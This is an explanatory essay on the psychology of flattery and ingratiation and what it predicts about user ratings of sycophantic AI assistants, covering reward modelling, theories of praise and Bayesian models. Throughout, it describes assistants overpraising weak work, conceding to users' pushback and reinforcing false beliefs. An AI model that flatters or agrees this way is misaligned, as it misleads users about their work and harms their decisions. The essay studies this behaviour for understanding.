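# The Social Psychology of Flattery and What It Predicts About Ratings of AI Assistants

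## What flattery and ingratiation are, and how AI assistants are rated

Flattery is praise given to please, whether or not the listener deserves it. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s as a form of ingratiation, the attempt to make a particular person like you, usually to gain something from them. Their work is often summarized as showing that people like those who flatter them, even when they suspect insincerity, but trust them less as the flattery continues. This claim now matters outside psychology because AI assistants often praise their users, and companies shape those assistants partly using users' ratings.

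Suppose someone who wants to open a café pastes a business plan into an AI assistant. The plan is weak because rent would take half the expected sales, and the sales figure is a guess. The assistant calls the plan brilliant and suggests a few wording changes, and the user clicks the thumbs-up. Three months later, after signing a lease, failing to get a loan, or hearing an accountant criticize the plan in detail, the user may have a very different opinion of the assistant.

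A short rating, such as a click, is a judgment that a user gives during or just after one exchange. A longer-run judgment, such as an opinion three months on, forms over weeks of use, when events have tested some of the advice. How well do short ratings predict longer-run judgments? If the common summary also applies to AI assistants, a flattering assistant should do well on short ratings and then lose ground. There is good evidence that flattering assistants do well on short ratings, but much less evidence that they later lose ground.

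### Jones's definition and his tactics

The standard definition of ingratiation comes from the social psychologist Edward E. Jones's 1964 book *Ingratiation*. He defined it as "a class of strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" in how attractive they find the ingratiator's personal qualities (quoted in Hamilton, 1983, *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*).

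The word "illicitly" narrows the definition. Jones also had a looser definition, which covered any behaviour designed to make oneself more attractive to someone, but he thought it too broad, as Tulips (1977) explains in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*. Nearly everyone tries to be liked, but the ingratiator also breaks a rule that the other person assumes is in force. Tulips illustrates this with the sociologist George Homans's view of social life as exchange, in which people expect rewards in proportion to what they put in. A student who exaggerates how much pressure they were under when they wrote an essay is trying to get more than their share. In the café case, the assumed rule is that the verdict depends on the plan.

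Jones sorted ingratiation tactics into praise of the other person, conformity with their opinions, and self-presentation. Later lists usually add favours. AllPsych's *When Does Ingratiating Yourself Work?* reports that a psychologist at the University of Cologne asked 272 students to describe an attempt at ingratiation, their own or someone else's, and that 271 of the accounts involved one of these four tactics.

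Each has a counterpart in what assistants do. The café reply is textbook praise of the other person, since it dwells on strengths and leaves out weaknesses. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which applies Jones's theory to language models, describes opinion conformity as ranging from plain agreement to a gradual "conversion" towards the other person's view. Assistants do something close to converting when users push back. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe models that begin with a counter-argument and then concede when the user presses, even though the user has not made a better argument. Self-presentation includes modesty as well as boasting, so a long apology for a small error would count, as would professed excitement about the café.

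Of the ingratiation tactics, doing favours is the loosest match for what AI assistants do. An assistant may offer, unasked, to draft a letter to the bank, but help is what the user came for. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* describes a similar problem in people. Helping a friend to study is ingratiation if you want to borrow the friend's car later, and plain helpfulness if you don't. Only the motive separates the two, and that test is awkward to apply to a language model.

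### Flattery without a motive

Du and colleagues argue that human sycophancy is a deliberate attempt to gain advantage, while machine sycophancy emerges from training data, optimisation objectives and design choices. On a strict reading of Jones, an assistant with no goals of its own therefore cannot ingratiate itself with anyone.

The older literature is less strict, however, and does not treat conscious scheming as essential. Vonk notes that people often ingratiate themselves without being aware of it, and that Jones himself described encounters in which one person wants something, the other enjoys the praise, and neither looks closely at what is going on.

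In *Flattery*, the philosophers Eylon and Heyd (2008) give a better reason for keeping the concept. They argue that a flatterer's compliment is worthless as information, even when it is true and the flatterer is a good judge, because the flatterer would have given a false compliment just as readily if it had been useful. In a note, they extend the point to flatterers who do not know their own reasons. The argument can go further than they take it, because it requires only that something other than merit produces the praise, and that could be a training process as well as a wish for promotion.

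When we apply the concept of flattery to AI assistants, we lose the ability to predict from a motive where the flattery will stop. An ambitious employee flatters the boss and ignores the temp, but an assistant's habits, as Du and colleagues point out, are statistical tendencies that apply across all topics and users. These habits also tend to be reactive, appearing once the user has revealed a view or a feeling, whereas a skilled human flatterer steers the conversation towards a chance to flatter.

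The phrase "the AI flatters its users" conflates a behaviour, a training process and a commercial interest. The behaviour is excessive praise, such as calling a weak plan brilliant, which anyone can observe without a theory of machine minds. The training process made such replies more likely, perhaps because people had approved of similar ones. The company has a commercial interest in being liked because satisfied users renew their subscriptions. Any of these can exist without the others. A model may overpraise because the text it learned from contains excessive praise, and a company that wants loyal customers may decide that flattery drives them away. Training comes closest to the "designed to influence" part of Jones's definition, because it can select behaviour for its effect on approval even if nobody planned the praise. The company is the easiest place to find an ulterior motive in the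 ordinary sense, meaning a reason for praising other than believing the praise.

### Sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an AI model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts warrant. This definition is convenient because it leaves out motive, but applying it requires some way to tell what the facts warrant.

Sycophancy is easy enough to identify with factual questions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as a response that repeats a user's incorrect claim. The test includes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that errors caused by ignorance don't count as sycophancy.

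For cases with no *y\**, such as a business plan, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* offers a measure taken from Jones: the gap between the model's independent evaluation and the one it gives the user. One could submit the café plan as a stranger's document, then as the user's own, and compare the verdicts. This method would miss a model that overpraises every plan, whoever wrote it, because there would be no gap between the two verdicts.

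Praise and agreement can also occur separately. A reply can praise the café owner's ambition but reject the sales forecast, or accept the forecast without praising anything. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes this distinction and cites evidence that the two are separable inside language models as well, so a finding about agreement may not hold for praise.

### The ingratiator's dilemma

People who most need to be liked have the most reason to flatter, but that need also makes them the hardest to believe. Psychologists call this the ingratiator's dilemma. Inverse's *Sucking Up to Your Boss Has Big Workplace Consequences, Warn Scientists* dates Jones's definition of it to 1990, but a 1964 theory already contained its elements. As Tulips describes that theory, the decision to ingratiate depends on how much a person wants some benefit, whether anyone else could supply it, and how likely the attempt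 is to work. Dependence on one powerful person raises the incentive but lowers the chance of success, because a listener who can see the need starts looking for an ulterior motive. In a passage that Hamilton quotes, Jones wrote that the transparent flatterer "loses ground and suffers from the attempt".

People seem to know this when they are the ones doing the ingratiating. Tulips describes a 1969 experiment by Stires and Jones in which an interviewer would assign each subject a well-paid or badly paid job. Some subjects believed the interviewer knew that the interviewer would make the choice, while others believed the interviewer expected a coin toss to decide. The first group described themselves more modestly, presumably because someone who knows they hold power is on guard against ingratiation.

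Status has a similar effect. Westphal and Shani's *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of corporate directors, describes high-status people as both the most attractive targets and the hardest to win over. According to the University of Michigan's account, directors who succeeded thought before a meeting about what they had in common with the colleague. This made them like the colleague more, and the colleague did not find them insincere. The Cologne students who had been targets of ingratiation likewise recalled it as more successful when the ingratiator did not depend on them, though this finding relies on memory and self-report.

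People can be suspicious of ingratiation and still respond to it with goodwill. In *The Curvilinear Effect of Newcomer Ingratiation on Leader–Member Exchange*, Wang, Liden and Liu (2025) ran three field studies of new employees and their supervisors. Supervisors saw the same behaviour as both an effort to build a relationship and self-serving, and the self-serving interpretation grew stronger as the ingratiation became more blatant.

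An assistant gives few of the signals that put a boss on guard. It has no career, and Du and colleagues note that it has no self-interest in the conventional sense and no fixed place in a hierarchy. The conversation is also usually private, so there are no bystanders, who spot insincerity more readily than its target does, according to a 1967 experiment by Jones and colleagues that Hamilton cites. The dilemma should therefore probably be less severe for an assistant than for an employee, at least early on. But a user who discovers that the assistant praises everybody's plan has reason to discount the praise, because something other than merit could explain it.

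Users hold power over assistants because their ratings can shape later versions. But someone clicking a thumbs-up, like the interviewer who believes in the coin toss, is unlikely to think they are handing out a reward.

### How companies collect ratings and use them

The simplest way to rate an AI assistant's reply is with one click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under it. Most replies get no click, and when one does, the company learns only that this user approved or disapproved of this reply. In a side-by-side choice, a user or a paid rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. This keeps differences between requests from affecting the comparison, though people still choose within minutes of reading.

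In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of the assistant and compares the groups on whatever it records, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, conversation length, and cancelled subscriptions. The company can also measure return visits without asking users anything, by counting how many come back the next day or the next month. These counts can cover a long period, but they measure behavior, and people return out of habit and convenience as well as esteem.

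Side-by-side choices become a training signal in a fairly direct way. Engineers fit a second model, a reward model, which gives every reply a score. They set the scores so that they reproduce people's choices under a formula such as this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55 times in 100, the formula puts the flattering reply about 0.2 points ahead. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, engineers adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores, and flattery adds about 0.2 points wherever a reply can include it. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the assistant to flatter users regularly. Whether it does depends on what else goes into the score, such as checks on accuracy, and on how strongly the engineers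 optimise for that score.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be used in the same way if engineers train a model to predict them, and OpenAI used this data as a reward signal in the April 2025 update that it withdrew within days for sycophancy. Companies more often use A/B tests and return visits to help decide which version to release, and then start the next round of training from that version.

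### Five outcomes that studies measure

Studies of flattery and of AI assistants report that people "preferred" one source to another or rated one "higher" than another. Those words can refer to at least five different things.

| Measure | What the researcher asks or records |
|---|---|
| Liking | How warmly the user feels towards the assistant |
| Perceived quality | How good the user thinks the reply is |
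| Trust in accuracy | How likely the user thinks it is that the assistant's statements are true |
| Intention to return | Whether the user plans to use the assistant again |
| Judgment in hindsight | What the user thinks of the advice once events have tested it |

The café owner's thumbs-up could express any of the first three, and the owner might struggle to say which. They can enjoy the reply and think it well written, but still not risk their savings on it. Liking a reply seems to improve people's view of its quality. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved both people's mood and their evaluations, even when they recognised that the feedback was insincere or inaccurate. Those better evaluations don't show that flattery raised trust in accuracy, which a study would have to measure separately.

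Intention to return is another separate measure, because people willingly go back to a source they partly distrust if it is quick and free. It also may not match how often they actually return.

Only when users rate the assistant in hindsight can they weigh its praise against what happened with the lease, the loan and the accountant. These ratings take a long time to collect, and they are noisy because a sound café can fail when the council digs up the road, and a badly planned one can survive because a rival closes. Users who have stopped using the assistant by then are also the hardest to find and ask.

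## Why people like those who praise them, and when they should stop believing them

Psychologists' theories of how people respond to praise make much more similar predictions about a first rating than about a twentieth. Suppose the café owner keeps using the assistant for the menu, the loan letter and the advertisement for a chef, and it praises every piece of work. The table shows what seven theories imply for the owner's ratings of the first and twentieth replies. These predictions are extrapolations, because the psychologists were not thinking about rating buttons when they developed the theories.

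| Theory | Central idea | First rating | Twentieth rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | People want to think well of themselves | High | Still high, unless earlier praise has met the need |
| Reciprocal liking | People like those who seem to like them | High | Higher, if the praise still seems personal |
| Attribution and discounting | People ask why someone praised them | High, because there is little to compare | Lower, if the praise looks indiscriminate |
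| Persuasion knowledge | People learn the tactics of those who want something from them | High for a novice | Usually lower, as the user learns the tactics |
| Dual attitudes | A quick reaction survives beneath a considered opinion | High for a fast click, lower after thought | Still warm for a fast click, whatever the considered opinion |
| Self-verification | People want others to see them as they see themselves | High if the user thinks the work is good, otherwise mixed | Lower for users who doubt their work |
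| Habituation | Repeated pleasures weaken | High | Lower, even without any suspicion |

### Why praise pleases

According to self-enhancement theory, people need to think well of themselves. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, trace the theory to the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1937. They list habits that fit it, including taking credit for successes, blaming circumstances for failures, and predicting a better future for oneself than for the average person. Praise directly serves this need. Flattery also agrees with the good opinion that most people already have of themselves, so they often fail to examine the flatterer's motives, according to Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) in *Too Naïve to Lead*. The theory gives no reason for repeated compliments to lose their effect, unless earlier ones have already satisfied the need.

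Reciprocal liking depends on what the praise seems to reveal about the person giving it. Rogers and colleagues note that norms of reciprocity make it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of you, and that a compliment makes people feel indebted, so they treat the person who gave it favourably in return. A thumbs-up is a very easy way to return a compliment from an AI assistant. A user's twentieth rating could even be higher than the first, since the exchange has had time to become something like a relationship.

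Praise wins a user's liking only while the user feels that it is meant for them. Du and colleagues contrast stock phrases such as "That's a great point" with replies from a companion app like Replika, which may mention a stressful meeting that the user described last week. Users have little reason to reciprocate a phrase that everyone gets. Personal praise should keep its appeal for longer, but Du and colleagues also expect it to do more harm. In their example, a user wants to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. "That's a great idea" offers some superficial encouragement, but a reply that also mentions the user's expertise in finance gives them a reason to go ahead.

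### Why praise raises doubts

Attribution theories describe how people explain what others do. The owner could attribute the word "brilliant" to the merit of the plan, the assistant's usual manner, or the company's wish to keep a subscriber. The more plausible the last two explanations are, the less the praise counts as evidence of merit, which psychologists call discounting. A single reply gives the owner little evidence for choosing among the explanations. After twenty replies they can compare, and if a careless loan letter got the same praise as a careful menu, the assistant's manner explains the praise better than the work does. Discounting takes some detachment, though, which comes more easily to onlookers than to the person being praised, as Roos Vonk's experiments also found.

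Persuasion knowledge is what people know about the tactics of those who want something from them. Friestad and Wright (1994) introduced the idea in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* to explain how people cope with advertising and selling. Isaac and Calder (2025) describe it in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* as consumers' familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to gain by using them.

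Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, propose that people are more likely to use what they know about persuasion when a persuasion motive comes readily to mind and they have mental capacity to spare. Someone trying to finish a loan letter before the bank closes has little capacity to spare, and an assistant gives few signs of a motive, so suspicion should have little effect on a first rating. Over twenty replies, that person has time to notice the assistant's habits or read about them in the news.

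What the owner learns doesn't have to make them trust the assistant less. *Beyond Skepticism* found in four studies that using persuasion knowledge can make a source more credible. An owner who knows that good teachers praise a draft's strengths before correcting it might recognise the same pattern in the assistant and trust it more. This applies only if the assistant also gives corrections.

### A quick reaction and a considered opinion

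Dual-attitude theory holds that a new opinion can override an old one without erasing it, whereas most theories of attitude change assume that the new opinion replaces the old. The same person can therefore have a quick, automatic reaction to a source (an implicit attitude) and a considered opinion that they would report if asked (an explicit attitude). A user may think "it says that to everybody" and still feel a little warmth on opening the app. The considered opinion overrides the automatic reaction when the person has the mental capacity to retrieve it. In a study from the Hong Kong university HKUST, the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found a split of this kind in people who had read a flattering shop leaflet (HKUST, 2010).

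If the theory is right, how quickly people give a rating matters, as well as where it comes in the sequence. A click made a second after reading mostly reflects the quick reaction, while a survey gives people time to correct it. Time can also help the flatterer, because the warm reaction stays while the reasons for doubt become harder to recall. This contradicts the common summary that time works against flattery.

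Repetition may affect explicit and implicit attitudes differently. In the *Of Two Minds* experiment, researchers gave people written information about a target's behaviour and also flashed positive or negative cues too briefly to notice. People's explicit attitudes followed the written information, while their implicit attitudes followed the cues, whose effect grew with each pairing. If compliments work like those cues, each of the twenty compliments adds a little warmth regardless of what the owner comes to think. The parallel is loose, though, because the owner can see the compliments and reason about them.

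*Split Feelings*, a study of political advertisements, found that familiarity improved people's implicit attitudes but did not change their explicit ones. The advertisements' emotional tone did not affect implicit attitudes, although the researchers had expected it to. This suggests that after twenty replies, a user might feel as much automatic warmth toward a blunt assistant as toward a flattering one, simply from getting used to it.

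### Wanting others to see you as you see yourself

William Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to confirm their settled view of themselves, even when that view is negative. A stable self-view helps people predict how others will treat them, so being contradicted is unsettling. An owner who thinks the plan is good will find "brilliant" both pleasant and confirming, as self-enhancement and self-verification would each predict. The two theories differ about an owner who knows that the sales figure is a guess, who should enjoy the praise but also feel that something is off.

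Kwang and Swann pooled the studies that could distinguish these motives and calculated two correlations for each kind of reaction. The first measured how much better people responded to positive than to negative feedback, whatever they thought of themselves. The second measured how much their response depended on whether the feedback matched their view of themselves.

| Reaction | Effect of positive feedback | Effect of matching feedback |
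|---|---|---|
| Feelings, all measures | .29 | .13 |
| Satisfaction with the feedback | .62 | .03 |
| Attraction to the evaluator | .34 | .35 |
| Judgments, all measures | .18 | .30 |
| Perceived accuracy of the feedback | .31 | .33 |
| Rating how much one wants to read some feedback | .41 | .27 |
| Choosing which feedback to read | .18 | .32 |

Satisfaction with the feedback is probably the closest measure here to a thumbs-up. It depended almost entirely on how positive the feedback was, though only a handful of studies measured it. The last two rows suggest that ratings don't always predict behaviour. Positive evaluations had the advantage when people rated how much they wanted to read them, but the match with their own view mattered more when they had to choose one.

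A later paper, *Consistency over flattery*, calls it premature to conclude that feelings mostly follow self-enhancement, because the earlier studies relied on what people said they felt. It looks for self-verification in implicit and behavioural responses instead. This is a fair objection to a theory of emotion, but it matters less for short ratings, which are also self-reports.

In close relationships, the balance seems to shift with the risk of rejection. Where a bad opinion might mean rejection, as in dating, a partner's positive views correlated more strongly with relationship quality (.31) than views that matched the person's self-view (.08). In marriages where rejection was unlikely, matching views mattered more (.19 against .05). One study that Kwang and Swann cite found that couples came to prefer accurate feedback to flattering feedback as their relationships lengthened. Users don't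 risk rejection by an assistant, so by this logic those who doubt their own work should tire of overpraise fairly soon. However, overpraise troubles spouses partly because it suggests that their partner expects more than they can deliver, and few people worry about disappointing an assistant. Marriage is also very different from using software, so these findings may not carry over.

Kwang and Swann also point out that roughly 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive views of themselves, so a study that never asks about self-views can't show whether praise worked because it was pleasant or because it seemed true. Companies' thumbs-up totals have the same problem because they don't record what users thought of the work before asking.

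### Boredom, and how to tell it from disbelief

Through habituation, a pleasant reaction weakens as the same stimulus is repeated, whatever the person thinks of the praiser's motives. The twentieth "brilliant" may therefore have little effect even on someone who believes it. This lowers liking for the praiser but doesn't change trust in the praiser's accuracy.

Boredom with praise is easy to confuse with disbelief. Du and colleagues expect users to tire of praise that feels mechanical, exaggerated or out of line with their actual performance, and perhaps to abandon the assistant. Mechanical praise may only be dull, but praise that doesn't fit the performance gives users a reason to stop believing it. Varying the compliments might win back users who are bored, but it wouldn't help with those who no longer believe the praise.

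Habituation, discounting and self-verification all predict that ratings will fall between the first reply and the twentieth, so a fall would not show which of them was responsible. A break in use would help to distinguish them. If the owner goes on holiday for a fortnight, habituation predicts that praise will please again afterwards. Dual-attitude theory also predicts a higher rating, because the owner's doubts will have faded. Discounting predicts no change, because the owner has learned nothing new about the assistant.

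Now suppose the owner takes no holiday, but the assistant says the chef's advertisement is badly written. Discounting predicts that the assistant's later praise will carry more weight, because it now seems to depend on the work. This could explain the result of Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder's gain-loss experiment, in which people preferred an evaluator who moved from criticism to praise over one who praised them throughout, though habituation could explain it too.

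Du and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their AI Sycophancy Processing Model. In it, users process praise either quickly, using rules of thumb, or slowly, by checking whether it is warranted. They may switch to checking when the praise conflicts with their own experience. The model predicts short-term benefits, such as confidence, a feeling of acceptance and more use of the assistant. Over the longer term, it predicts overconfidence, emotional dependence and weaker critical thinking.

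The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment of its own. Its conclusion calls for studies that follow users over time to find the point at which benefits turn into harms. Most of the long-term harms fall on the user and would not lower the assistant's ratings, so an overconfident, dependent user might give top marks for years. Of the outcomes in the model, fatigue most clearly predicts falling ratings, but the model also allows for repeated praise to inflate trust until users defer to the assistant.

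### How much repeated praise should teach a user: a Bayesian illustration

How much a user should discount praise depends on what they can learn from it, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much this varies. Suppose an honest assistant praises good work 90% of the time and poor work 20% of the time, while a flatterer praises both 95% of the time. The user initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant is a flatterer, or odds of 0.2 to 0.8, which is 0.25.

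Each time the assistant praises a piece of work, the owner can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to update the odds that the assistant is a flatterer. The owner multiplies those odds by the chance that a flatterer would have praised the work, divided by the chance that an honest assistant would have.

- After two praises of work that the owner knows is poor, the odds are 0.25 × (0.95 / 0.20)² ≈ 5.6, a probability of about 85%.
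- After ten praises of work that the owner believes is good, the odds are 0.25 × (0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43, a probability of about 30%.

Praise for work that the user knows is poor is diagnostic evidence, meaning that it lets the user tell honest praise from indiscriminate praise. The user learns very little from ten compliments on good work, because an honest assistant would have given nearly all of them too. It would take 58 compliments on good work to raise as much suspicion as two on bad work.

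Genuine agreement and sycophantic agreement, as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* defines them, can be word for word the same. When they are, a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell from the wording which one they have received.

People learn more from repeated praise when they doubt their work. The 30% figure assumes the owner is certain all ten pieces of work are good. An owner who is independently 90% sure of each piece would reach about 49% after ten praises. One who thinks each piece is as likely to be poor as good would reach 98%, because an honest assistant would almost never praise ten such pieces in a row.

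This makes flattery harder to detect for people who overrate their own work. If two owners submit the same ten documents, five of them poor, and the assistant praises all ten, the owner who can tell which five are poor ends up more than 99% sure that the assistant is a flatterer. The owner who thinks all ten are good ends up only 30% sure. Although their conversations were identical, the second owner sees less need for a frank critic and would gain more from one.

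Later events can supply the diagnostic evidence. *Sycophantic Praise* found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what the user has produced, and outsiders can judge a business plan in a way they can't judge "you are fantastic". If the accountant explains in detail why the plan fails, the owner can count the compliment from three months earlier as praise for poor work.

The more an owner suspects flattery, the less praise should raise their confidence. Using the same numbers, if an owner is 50% sure that the plan is good, praise from an assistant they know to be honest should raise this to 82%. If they think there is a 20% chance that the assistant is a flatterer, praise should raise it to 72%, and if they think the chance is 85%, to only 53%. Praise from an assistant they know to be a flatterer should leave them at 50%, which matches Eylon and Heyd's argument that a flatterer's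 compliment carries no information.

### Flatterers who are hard to catch

An occasional criticism protects a flatterer very well. After ten compliments on work that the owner believes is good, a single criticism of such work lowers the owner's suspicion from 30% to about 18%, below where it started. Eylon and Heyd doubt that people can always detect a crafty flatterer who never exaggerates. They argue that only an over-suspicious person is safe from such a flatterer, but that this person also rejects honest compliments.

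In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with a fuller model. Their simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and states an opinion in each round. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. With a fixed probability, it reports whatever will best support the opinion the user has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise, it reports a true item at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false.

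Some of the simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and kept estimating how sycophantic it was as they talked to it. These users were misled much less often than trusting ones. But chatbots that were sycophantic in 10% to 50% of their replies still misled them significantly more often than an impartial chatbot did. At 60% and above, the risk fell because users quickly noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the replies. A chatbot limited to true statements misled these wary users more often than one that could invent things. The researchers suspect that selective truth is harder to detect statistically.

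Repeated agreement can also make a user more confident in a wrong idea without revealing anything about the assistant. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this happens even to someone who reasons well. The user proposes a hypothesis, and the assistant offers examples chosen to fit it rather than drawn from the world at large. The user then takes each example as independent support. If the café owner believes students will fill the place in the afternoons and asks for examples, ten stories of busy student cafés are little evidence of how many such cafés stand empty.

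### What the calculation leaves out

The café calculation allows for only two kinds of assistant. Under its numbers, an owner who overrates their work and hears from an honest assistant that half of it is poor should conclude that the assistant is almost certainly honest. A real owner might instead decide that the assistant is a bad judge of cafés.

This account also leaves out pleasure. An owner who is 85% sure that the assistant flatters everyone may still enjoy the reply and click the thumbs-up.

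People also have a reason to keep believing praise. A user who decides that an assistant is a flatterer must give up its past compliments, and Eylon and Heyd think everyone is prone to suppress information that casts doubt on an admirer's sincerity. They cite the conspirator in *Julius Caesar* who flatters Caesar by saying that Caesar hates flatterers. Even people who suspect flattery don't always pull back. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe during weeks of chatbot conversations that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusion continued to deepen. The same paper cites studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

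Finally, Bayes' rule assumes that the owner remembers all the evidence. Two instances of praise for poor work bring the owner to 85% only if the owner still remembers the first when the second arrives. In ordinary use they might come six weeks apart, with dozens of unremarkable replies in between. By then the owner may have forgotten that the assistant once praised a loan letter addressed to the wrong bank.

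## Experiments on flattery between people

In most experiments on flattery, one person praises another, and a researcher then asks the recipient or a bystander what they think of the flatterer. These experiments are good evidence that people like those who flatter them. They are weaker evidence about the effects of continued flattery, because in nearly all of them the flatterer gives praise only once.

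### Which tactics work, and what happens when the motive shows

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) is a meta-analysis of earlier research. Ingratiation slightly raised people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance and raised their liking for the ingratiator significantly more. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an essay for people who want to earn more so that they can give it away, gives the number of studies as 69 and lists Gordon's averages for each tactic. The averages are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person.

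| Tactic | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 |
| Opinion conformity | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 |
| Several tactics, or the participant's own choice | 0.10 |
| Favours | 0.05 |

A d of 0.31 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, then about 59 times in 100 a randomly chosen flattered person would rate the other person higher than a randomly chosen unflattered person would. With no effect, the figure would be 50.

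Flattery ranks first only among these broad categories. The low figure for self-presentation averages very different behaviours. Modesty scored 0.77 and apologising for poor performance 0.59, both far above flattery, while self-promotion scored −0.17, so it did harm. Flattery was by far the best tactic with superiors, but agreeing with people of similar rank worked almost as well as flattering them.

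Ingratiation was less effective when the motive was obvious, but according to the same essay, people who realised that someone was flattering them for gain generally still appreciated it. Effects were much larger in laboratory studies than in field studies, where the average effect was negative.

One reader of the essay offered the explanation that ingratiation works on strangers in a laboratory but fails among colleagues, who have time to see through it. The essay's writer replied that the setting stopped predicting the result once Gordon had allowed for how obvious the ingratiation was. The reader could still be right, because if ingratiation becomes more obvious to colleagues after they have watched it for months, holding obviousness constant removes the effect the reader described. Gordon's figures fit the view that flattery fails when people notice it, but we can't tell from them whether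 people notice it more as time passes.

The essay also describes a review of 23 studies by Higgins and colleagues, in which ingratiation had a correlation of .23 with career success, compared with .26 for rational argument and .01 for self-promotion. The correlation doesn't show that ingratiation caused the success, because people who are already doing well under a boss may be friendlier to that boss.

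### Why recipients are kinder judges than observers

Gordon found that the effect of ingratiation also depended on whether the person judging had received it or only watched. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, similarly found that job candidates' attempts to make a good impression in interviews raised ratings from the people they were trying to impress more than ratings from observers.

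Researchers can study this gap by keeping the behaviour the same and changing who receives it. In the method Roos Vonk describes in *Ingratiation*, some participants meet an ingratiating person, while others watch the same episode directed at someone else. If the two groups judge the ingratiator differently, the difference must come from being the target.

Vonk's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002) reports experiments on why recipients and observers judge flattery differently. Recipients may pay less attention because they are busy with the conversation, while observers have little to do but watch. Self-esteem may also contribute. Most people think well of themselves, so a compliment that sounds excessive to an observer may sound accurate to the recipient. Recipients may also want to believe the compliment.

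According to Rogers and colleagues, Vonk's experiments best supported the explanation that recipients rate flatterers well because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. Observers, who don't get the pleasure of being praised, are more likely to suspect a cynical motive. Rogers and colleagues also cite Vonk's finding that flatterers gain credibility, which matters here because most of this research measures liking and provides little evidence about trust. Flattery seems able to raise both, at least in a first encounter.

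Chan and Sengupta's experiments with a flattering shop leaflet are evidence against inattention being the main reason flattery works. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive, yet it still influenced them. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who had just written about something they wanted to change in themselves. This suggests that self-esteem matters, but not because praise sounds accurate to people who think well of themselves.

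If this gap between recipients and observers of praise carries over to AI assistants, paid raters are likely to judge flattering replies more harshly than users do. The café owner who clicks the thumbs-up has received the praise, while a paid rater who compares two replies to a stranger's request is an observer.

### The slime effect

Observers particularly dislike people who are nice only to their superiors, which Vonk called the "slime effect" in 1998. Vonk's *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (1999) reports a related experiment in which 129 people judged how favourable 20 behaviours were. The behaviours were directed at either the actor's superior or a subordinate. Participants gave likeable behaviour more moderate ratings when it was directed at a superior.

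This looks like ordinary discounting. Someone who brings the boss a coffee might want a promotion, but someone who brings the trainee a coffee is probably just being nice. To spot the pattern, though, an observer has to see how the same person treats people of different rank, and the boss often sees only how that person treats superiors. The café owner is in a similar position because they see how the assistant responds to their own plan but never to anyone else's.

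### A flattering leaflet from a shop

Chan and Sengupta's 2010 experiments are the most directly relevant to how the effect of flattery changes over time. Participants read a leaflet for a new department store that described the goods and praised the reader's impeccable sense of style. Readers had little reason to believe the compliment, since it was printed in a leaflet by people who had never met them, and the store plainly wanted to sell clothes.

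The researchers first measured what participants thought of the leaflet and the store. They gave some participants only five seconds per question to capture implicit attitudes, and gave others unlimited time to capture explicit ones. HKUST reports that the hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more positively. The sincerity result is more surprising, given how obvious the motive was.

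Scientific American reports that participants' implicit attitudes, or quick reactions, were also better than their considered opinions at predicting how likely they said they were to buy from the store in future and to join its club. However, these were stated intentions about a store that didn't exist.

### What changed after three days

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and a coupon for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately after reading, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of a second group who came back three days later to choose. Chan and Sengupta had predicted this from dual-attitude theory, expecting the warm reaction to outlast the doubts.

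People who chose three days after reading the leaflet were more likely to pick the flatterer than people who chose straight after reading it. Because these were different people, the result doesn't show that anyone's own opinion improved. The choice also carried little risk, since a coupon for a disappointing shop costs nothing, and people may take one from a shop they don't trust.

Participants received no second leaflet during the three days, and none bought a blouse because of the first one and then heard a friend criticize it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that time alone leads people to see through flattery. It doesn't show whether flattery would have lost its appeal if it had been repeated or followed by bad news.

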